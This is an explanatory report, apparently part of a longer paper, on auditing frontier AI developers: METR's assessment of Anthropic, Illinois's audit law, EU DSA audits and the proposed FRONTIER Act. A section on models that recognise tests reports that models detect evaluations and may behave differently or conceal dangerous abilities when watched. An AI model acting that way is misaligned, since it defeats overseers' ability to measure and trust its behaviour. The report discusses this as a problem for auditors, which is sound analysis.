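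The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It estimated from interviews and other evidence that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025.

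METR gave little weight to some of the evidence, including informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Experiments done quickly may still produce nothing useful, and each may still have to wait for a training run.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, arguing that one unusually large training run may have caused a single jump in the scores. METR also relied on non-public evidence,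 which it says strengthened its confidence in the finding.

### What METR found in the August report

METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold.

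In the private report, the company gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered an overall speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but few readers would have guessed that the number was so close to 2. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

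This was METR's second critical review in six months. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In early November it told prospective investors that it might be about to meet the threshold, and after METR's reports came out, it said in an updated filing that it had. It cited its expectations for future models as well as the current pace. METR may have influenced the change, but a company also has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors.

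### The missing evidence

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

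Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

This concern is reasonable, since an explanation of what speeds up AI research would help anyone who wants to speed it up. It justifies withholding the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a shortened report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, the regulator. No law required Anthropic to do this.

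### What voluntary access depends on

Anthropic let an outsider examine sensitive data, and the outsider published an unwelcome conclusion. The EPA's laboratory tests, by contrast, failed to expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in an earlier pilot, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes as giving assessors more direct access and editorial independence than previous evaluations had.

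The companies have since arranged longer stays. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk teams, except to customer data and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other assessors have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

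In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

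In all these arrangements the developer chooses the assessor, sets the limits of the assessment and can decline to repeat it. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR has no fee to lose by being strict, but it could lose the access it needs for its work. It has evidently been willing to take that risk, though other assessors might be more cautious. Developers with something serious to hide are also the least likely to invite any assessor.

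### No agreed measure of acceptable risk

An inspector can compare a car's measured nitrogen oxide emissions with the legal limit. There is no agreed limit on how likely a catastrophe from an AI model can be before the developer should stop, so two assessors could both estimate the chance at one in 10,000 a year and still disagree on whether that is acceptable.

Anthropic's threshold is a number, which seems to avoid this problem, but it measures the speed of research and not the danger, and even the speed is hard to establish. When METR varied its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The estimates fall on both sides of the threshold of 2, so an auditor could have defended either answer about whether the company had crossed it. METR's team members disagreed with one another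 after seeing the same evidence.

A developer could reduce the ambiguity by specifying in advance which benchmarks and calculations count. That would make a compliance audit easier, but the developer could then optimize for those specific measures, as carmakers did. It also wouldn't settle how much security the developer needs once it crosses the threshold.

### Models that change within weeks

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer may retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change the filters around it, and people may start to use it differently.

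METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic's research was moving at twice its former speed, the company made more than seven months' progress at the old rate in those 16 weeks. Annual audits, like those under ISO 42001, would leave much longer gaps.

Under the proposal, each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would closely examine slow-changing matters such as governance at regular intervals, and return after a major release or a serious incident. Software would monitor what changes daily. Reviews tied to public releases would come too late for models that the company already uses internally, so deploying a model internally should also trigger a review.

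Continuous monitoring requires permanent access, which makes the auditor more dependent on good relations with the company. It also makes a simple certificate less useful, because a customer would need to know whether the certificate still applied on any given day.

### Models that recognise tests

Many AI models can tell when someone is testing them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports on its tests of models before release. In nearly every case, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends.

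A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal workings to look for signs that the suspicion affected behaviour. The company linked awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the older Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company doesn't say how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better. Without that information, an auditor can't correct the test results for the effect of this awareness.

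OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to detect respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One might have expected the reverse, with models behaving better when they know about the test. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing them. However, the study covered only one kind of behaviour, and it doesn't rule out a model that hides something more dangerous during tests.

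Volkswagen's engineers wrote their defeat device on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. As models get better at detecting inconsistencies in general, they also get better at detecting those in tests, such as invented data or a suspiciously convenient obstacle. Requiring developers to disclose defeat devices or penalising them for fraud would therefore achieve little here, because the developer may be as misled as the auditor.

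Developers already collect records of what their models do in real use, and examining them is the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road. But an auditor can't wait for a model to help with a real biological attack, so some of the most important tests have to remain artificial.

Auditors can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which may mention that the model suspects it is being tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. If models stop writing down such suspicions, auditors will need access to the models' internal workings, which only the developer can grant.

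### Who could do the audits, and at what cost

Anthropic and OpenAI have named assessors from about half a dozen organisations, and METR works with both companies. Several of these organisations are specialists. SecureBio specialises in biology and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, so neither could audit a whole company alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia, and they list growing the profession quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges.

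Audits would require a fairly small number of people. Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months. If each of the 12 companies that had published a safety framework by May 2025 needed six auditors year-round, the total would be 72. But these auditors would need rare skills that developers also want to hire, and cooling-off periods would temporarily keep some of them from doing audits.

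Six people working for four months do two person-years of work. At an invented cost of $400,000 per person per year, the team would cost $800,000. This would be a negligible expense for the hypothetical frontier developer in the earlier example, which has a yearly revenue of $20 billion, and a one-month delay to a release would cost it 250 times as much. An AAL-2 audit of the whole company would cost more than $800,000 and would also take up the time of the developer's own experts. A smaller company near the frontier might find it harder to spare its experts than to pay for the audit.

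Some sceptics may conclude that only people who could build a frontier model can audit one. If they are right, independent audits would be close to impossible, because nearly all of those people work for a developer, used to work for one or compete with one. METR's experience gives this argument some support. Its view of what might slow Anthropic's research changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it relied on the company's researchers to explain the data.

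Checking something often takes less skill than making it. The West Virginia researchers exposed Volkswagen without designing a diesel engine, and an auditor doesn't have to train a model to find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised or restricted access to its weights. METR found that the public risk report understated the acceleration, and McCandlish, who helps run the company, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The British and American government institutes have also found safety problems through testing, which developers then fixed before release. Outsiders may have an advantage, because colleagues who work closely can stop questioning each other's assumptions.

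These replies are weaker for adequacy assessments. Judging whether a model conceals a dangerous ability takes research skills close to those of the people who trained it. Auditors could hire former developers after a cooling-off period, but even an excellent researcher can't assess records that the company never mentions. METR worked largely from data that Anthropic's own staff had gathered.

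## Illinois: a yearly audit required by law

METR could examine Anthropic only because the company agreed. From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The requirement comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The similar laws in California and New York do not require an audit.

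The bill passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, while several technology trade groups opposed it. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit clause, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the clause was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry.

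### Who has to do what, and when

The Act covers developers of general AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only large developers need an audit, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A young company could therefore train a very capable model with investors' money and stay exempt from the audit until its revenue passed $500 million. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), only a handful of models had passed the computing threshold by July 2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

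Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights, its response to incidents and the risks of using models internally. It covers catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

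Law firms disagree about when these duties begin. Cooley (2026) gives January 2028 as the start date for the whole law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the disclosure statement and whistleblower protection in 2027, but its list of duties beginning in 2028 seems to include incident reports. Wilson Sonsini says that most provisions start in 2027, and the text of the Act supports this reading. Its last section sets a general effective date of 1 January 2027, and only the clauses on the framework and the audit give a later date.

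| Duty | Who | From |
|---|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | Large developers | January 2027 |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | All frontier developers | January 2027 |
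| Send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | January 2027 |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | January 2027 |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | January 2027 |
| Publish and follow a framework | Large developers | January 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large developers | January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, if later |

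The Act sets a date for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

### What the auditor may see and must report

The firms also differ on what the auditor checks. Cooley and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act, while DLA Piper (2026) limits it to the section on frameworks. DLA Piper is right, though that section also contains the rules on transparency reports, internal use and misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to examine them. This is odd, because the Act also lets developers follow an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits that do cover incident reporting. (A federal bill proposes a similar audit.)

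The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It may restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The Act doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff or run tests on a model, although interviews were an important part of METR's work at Anthropic.

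The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. The auditors have to list their names, methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the report.

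Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why. The state also receives the redacted copy, and the developer may keep the redactions even if officials ask for access. A developer could therefore probably keep both the regulator and the public from seeing the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

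### Independence and penalties

The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor can still lose a client by being strict, as in Gujarat. That threat may be even stronger in Illinois, because an auditor with only a dozen possible clients can hardly afford to lose one. The Act doesn't provide for anyone to license auditors, assign them to developers or repeat their work.

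Only the state attorney general can sue under the Act. A first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million, and each later one can cost three times that. Violations include skipping the audit, misleading the public and failing to follow the company's own framework.

These fines are small for the companies concerned. In the earlier hypothetical example, a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion lost $200 million by delaying a model for a month. If its framework promised a test that takes a month, skipping the test would save $200 million and risk a fine of at most $3 million. The condition c < p × F + m then fails even if the auditor is certain to catch the violation, unless the publicity would cost the developer more than $197 million. The maximum fine for a first failure to hire an auditor is close to the $800,000 that a team of six might cost for four months.

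Publicity may well matter more than the fines. Cooley warns clients that audit reports could show regulators where to look and be used as evidence in lawsuits. A company that sells shares to the public would also have to consider how investors would react to a bad report. Both effects depend on whether auditors report what they find and how much of it remains after redaction.

### A vague promise and a precise one

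The Illinois audit is a compliance audit, so it checks only whether a developer follows its own framework. NYU Stern's centre quotes one real commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", as an example of language that nobody can audit.

Suppose one developer's framework contains that sentence. A second developer promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and that the developer will not sell any model that scores above 40% without its board's approval. Each company releases five models in a year. The first company consults nobody. The second has four models tested in time, but the laboratory is busy and tests the fifth nine days after release.

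The second company's auditor can compare the release dates with the laboratory's reports and read the board's minutes. The late test is probably a material deviation, so the auditor must describe it, explain it and recommend a remedy, and the attorney general could seek a fine. The second company gets the worse report even though it tested all five models, because the first company said only that it "may" ask for advice, so its auditor has nothing to report on this point.

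Neither auditor has to say whether 40% is a sensible limit. If the second company raised the limit to 60%, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and the next auditor would check the company against the new figure.

The design's most serious weakness is that it rewards companies for promising little, since their lawyers will notice this long before the first audit. The Act limits the problem somewhat. A company that weakens a published promise has to do so publicly, and a framework must include thresholds to cover the required topics, though almost any threshold will satisfy that requirement.

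The case for starting with a compliance audit is that it checks facts somebody could later recheck, such as the date on which a laboratory ran a test, while there is no accepted measure of adequate safety. An audit can also catch the ordinary failures of busy companies, such as delayed tests or outdated access lists. Legislators were also able to pass the requirement, with support from two of the companies it will bind.

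That support may also reflect an expectation that compliance would be easy. Crowell & Moring notes that on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match the three state laws. Critics can also argue that customers and politicians may take a clean report to mean that a model is safe. A state that has created an audit may then feel less need to decide how much safety it wants.

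NYU Stern's centre supports the modest start but wants other states to set substantive standards for frameworks. As an intermediate step, legislators could require each promise to specify who will do what, by when, and what result would stop a release. They could do this without deciding how much risk is acceptable, and it would remove much of the advantage of vague wording.

### Auditing standards that don't exist yet

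The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, the first part of that phrase refers to the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules are useful for things such as independence, evidence and record-keeping, but they don't specify how many test logs an auditor should read before accepting that a developer tested its models properly, or how to tell whether the logs are complete. No generally accepted standard covers this yet, though the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose could cover part of it.

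The rules on who qualifies are almost as open. Auditors need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that no licence, registry or disciplinary board exists for this work. Their company sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from a new profession, but their description of the candidates is convincing. Accounting firms can audit a company against written controls but lack experience with frontier models. Specialist laboratories understand the models but don't normally certify compliance. Latham & Watkins (2026), in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, also expects qualified auditors to be scarce and advises developers to start looking now.

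The law forbids auditors from having a financial interest in the developer. It does not forbid research ties, though Malackowski and Malackowski say it does. It is unclear whether METR's free use of Anthropic's models would count as a financial interest.

Trade groups used the lack of auditors and standards to argue that the requirement was premature. Europe's medical device rules and the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme show that such shortages can cause problems. The problem is probably less serious in Illinois, because the law will cover far fewer companies. A developer that can't find an auditor could also keep selling its models, at the risk of a fine, so a shortage wouldn't keep products off the market. NYU Stern's centre suggests that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers the Act, publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Without guidance,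 the first few auditors and the companies that hire them will largely define the standard.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

Europe has had a mandate of much the same form for three years. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year at their own expense, as Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit* confirms. The audits check whether companies meet duties such as handling reports of illegal content, protecting children and reducing "systemic" risks to society.

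The first 19 services published their reports in late 2024. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations that auditors had to assess. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* adds that many of the big firms already had business relationships with the platforms.

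The auditors did find violations. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 19 of the 23 services in the second round received a negative overall opinion. The most common failure, found at 43% of services, was not telling people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to appeal.

Most of these findings concern procedures that are easy to verify. The auditors were much more cautious about the broader duties. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY had agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to give opinions on what the law means. EY copied out the legal text and added Meta's own definition where one existed. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook took this to mean seven violations in a year, after which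 it blocks the user for 24 hours. Holznagel found no instance of EY calling one of Meta's definitions inadequate. Zalando, an online fashion shop, also had to interpret unclear duties and set benchmarks for its own audit.

In Europe the law sets the standard, yet auditors still checked companies largely against the companies' own interpretations of it. Auditors in Illinois will have even less reason to question a company's standard, because the company writes it. However, Holznagel considers it useful that the European audit reports revealed the companies' interpretations, which outsiders had not known. An Illinois auditor could likewise report how a developer interprets the vague words in its framework.

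Holznagel also found little sign of thorough testing. The large accounting firms declined to give an opinion on the design and operation of the platforms' algorithms, including the recommender systems that decide what users see. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of all 19 first-round reports, identifies significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency. An auditor of a frontier developer could similarly confirm that a safety test took place without assessing the test's quality.

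Many auditors also refuse to judge a duty while the European Commission is investigating the platform over it, arguing that the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook for this reason. The practice continues in the third round, where KPMG gave no conclusion on TikTok's protection of minors, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Holznagel sees no legal basis for this practice, which leaves the areas where a violation is most likely unaudited.

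### What happened to a strict auditor

By contrast, the consulting firm FTI judged X, formerly Twitter, even on the duties under investigation. It was the only auditor in the first round to give a negative opinion on how a platform assesses and reduces systemic risks. X claimed to have done a separate assessment of its data-related risks but couldn't produce it.

X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these risks, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO, which belongs to the industry group that advises auditors not to judge matters under investigation, and BDO withheld its opinion on those matters. KPMG found that X received no negative opinion on any individual obligation in the second round, although the overall opinion was negative because of the number of open investigations. Albert sees the switch as a sign that platforms can capture the audits.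 The Illinois law would also allow a developer to switch auditors in this way.

One case doesn't prove a pattern, and AliExpress is evidence against one. It also changed auditors after the first round, and its auditor in 2026, FTI, found that it had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe goods were effective enough. FTI has also failed Pornhub on protecting minors two years in a row, but an auditor can't force a company to comply, and Pornhub still refuses to check ages across its site.

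### Whether the platforms improved

KPMG, which itself audits several of the services, reports that the share of negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Some of this improvement is probably real, since platforms had another year to set up procedures and hire compliance staff. But the three categories of opinion add up to 100% in both years, so the figures apparently exclude the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. Four platforms were also new in the second round. Above all, nobody independently repeated the measurements, the way engineering colleges did in Gujarat, so we can't tell from the figures whether platforms improved or auditors became more lenient.

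The results also depend on how each auditor counts. Within a year, Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service. Its auditor graded whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each grade to every obligation in the article, so one failure could count several times.

The price of the audits doesn't seem to be public. Zalando's report is 221 pages long, so the audits are unlikely to be cheap. Euronews (2025) reports that the Commission charged the largest platforms €58.2 million in supervisory fees in 2024, but these fees fund the Commission's own work, and the platforms pay for the audits separately.

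The Commission's supervision gives the DSA more force than the audits do. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover (Compact, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). For the hypothetical developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, or 400 times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its verification badges and for failings in its advertising archive. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) describes a case built on X's internal documents and on evidence from civil society groups. Such groups can gather their own evidence because they can use X themselves, but they can't use a model that a developer keeps internal, so Illinois will depend more heavily on its auditors' reports.

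OpenAI will be audited under both the Illinois law and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026, which makes it subject to the DSA's audit requirement. The European audit will examine whether OpenAI meets its DSA duties for ChatGPT, while the Illinois audit will examine whether OpenAI keeps the promises in its own framework.

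## Licensed private verifiers: the FRONTIER Act and state schemes

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether AI developers keep their own promises. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further for the largest developers. Government-licensed private bodies, which the bill calls independent verification organisations (IVOs), would judge whether these companies' safeguards are good enough.

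### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield described the underlying idea in 2020 and called it a regulatory market. The government chooses the outcome and requires companies to buy oversight from private regulators. These regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, compete for customers under government supervision. Clark and Hadfield distinguish this from self-regulation, in which companies choose the outcome themselves.

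"Regulatory Markets for AI Safety" illustrates its proposal with attacks that fool the AI in commercial drones. A government might set a maximum number of accidents per million flights and let competing private regulators look for the cheapest way to stay below it. A European notified body, by contrast, checks products against requirements that legislators and standards committees have already written.

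The main argument for a market is that it could attract money and talent that governments lack. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the entire budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion.

Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that companies may capture their private regulators. They treat the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings, and the private certification of medical devices as a more hopeful example. PIP's breast implants are a reason to doubt that example. A regulatory market also works only if the government can tell whether it is getting the outcome it wants. Officials can count drone accidents every year, but they may not see an AI catastrophe until it is too late to replace the private regulator.

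Hadfield's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), which supports an earlier draft of the bill, argues that the government shouldn't do the testing itself. Nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a powerful model safe. The best independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Legally requiring developers to hire verifiers would give such organisations reliable access and paying customers, which would give them more reason to develop the missing tests.

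### Who would need a verifier

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their duties grow with their size. The bill's two financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Class | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Compulsory outside check |
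|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and continuing assessment by an IVO |

The federal bill would cover most of the young, investor-funded companies that the Illinois audit leaves out, because its lower revenue threshold is $50 million over three years. But a company must exceed both thresholds, so one that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would still not need an outside check.

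A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, methods, staff qualifications and arrangements for keeping up with the technology. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, which would limit the advantage companies in Illinois gain by making vague promises.

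Hadfield compares an IVO's work to a crash test, which somewhat overstates what the bill requires. Under the bill, IVOs assess a company's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards, but they are not expressly required to test a model. An IVO could still do so, because the developer must give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

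IVOs would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both.

Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it causes a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. If another IVO puts the chance at 6%, the expected harm is $60 billion and the model fails. No accepted method can determine which estimate is right.

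The definition also wrongly compares total benefits with total risk, ignoring what another safeguard would achieve. If a $10 million safeguard halved the 1% risk, it would prevent $5 billion in expected harm. But the model already passes without it, and under the bill, IVOs recommend only the corrections needed to reach the acceptable level. This comparison also lets developers of more useful models impose more danger on everyone else. A better rule would also require every precaution that prevents more harm than it costs.

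### One developer's first assessment

Suppose Congress passes the bill on 1 March 2027. Northgate, an invented developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, spends enough on AI to count as very large. By March 2028, Northgate must publish a framework and hire an auditor to check whether it follows that framework, much as in Illinois.

The duty to hire an IVO starts later, a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that has room for a client. If that happens in February 2028, Northgate has until February 2029. This should prevent a shortage of verifiers like the one Europe had with medical devices, but slow licensing would delay the duty indefinitely.

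Northgate chooses an IVO, which must report at least every six months. On 1 June 2029 the IVO reports that an unreleased model is good at breaking into computer systems and that too many engineers can copy its weights. The IVO recommends limiting access and monitoring every use. It must send the report to Northgate and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Northgate can't have it softened before officials see it.

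Northgate has 14 days to describe what it will do. On 15 June it agrees to the monitoring but refuses to limit access, because that would slow its research. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion, and it calls the plan inadequate. By 1 July, Northgate must send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the original report. Officials can demand the full version, which they cannot do in Illinois, and the Under Secretary can review whether the redactions were justified.

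If Northgate gives the model new tools in August and the IVO decides that its earlier findings no longer hold, it must send a supplementary report within seven days. This partly solves the problem of audits that go out of date within weeks.

The bill is less clear about what happens if Northgate still refuses to limit access. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, blocking its access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting what the company has done. Refusing to hire an IVO for a year could cost $365 million, compared with at most $3 million for a violation in Illinois. But no clause plainly penalises a developer that reports honestly and on time that it won't follow a recommendation. Much would depend on the rules the Under Secretary must write on when corrective action is mandatory.

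The bill does provide for emergencies. If the IVO finds that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continues. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can lead to prison. But if Northgate's problem is serious without being imminent, the only pressure might come from publicity and the Under Secretary's rules.

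### What a lenient verifier would lose

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. The experiments on auditors in Gujarat make this a serious objection. The bill requires a very large developer to retain an IVO but doesn't specify who pays. It forbids fees that depend on the result of the yearly compliance audit, but the section on IVOs has no such ban and leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules. Those rules might address the fees, but they could hardly take the choice of IVO away from developers, since the bill itself requires developers to hire one.

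Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, replies that competing verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes. His statement appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Under the bill, an IVO must lose its licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and the failure occurred because the developer didn't make them.

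This gives an IVO a reason to put warnings in writing, but the threat may be too remote to offset the fear of losing a client. Suppose an IVO has one client, worth $50 million in future profits. A strict report adds ten percentage points to the chance of losing the client, at an expected cost of $5 million. A lenient report adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would end the IVO's licence, at an expected cost of only $0.5 million. If the IVO had ten such clients, losing its licence would cost $500 million, and the two expected costs would be equal. But there may not be ten very large developers, and they won't all hire the same IVO.

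The Under Secretary could increase the threat by checking IVOs' work before anything goes wrong. The bill allows, but doesn't require, officials to order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, much like the rechecks in Gujarat. Using this power would take federal staff. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that the June draft would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it.

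The bill makes IVOs immune except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Victims of an AI catastrophe therefore could not sue an IVO for negligence, whereas patients in France could sue the certifier of PIP's implants. One argument for the immunity is that a single catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier, and that prospect might deter good ones from entering the market. But the immunity leaves a careless IVO with little to lose except its licence. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so.

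Congress could fix the weakest part of this design by having the Under Secretary assign the IVO from a shortlist and charge the developer a fixed fee. IVOs could still compete for places on the list by developing better tests. However, the quality of oversight would depend more on the government's choices, which supporters of regulatory markets want to avoid.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

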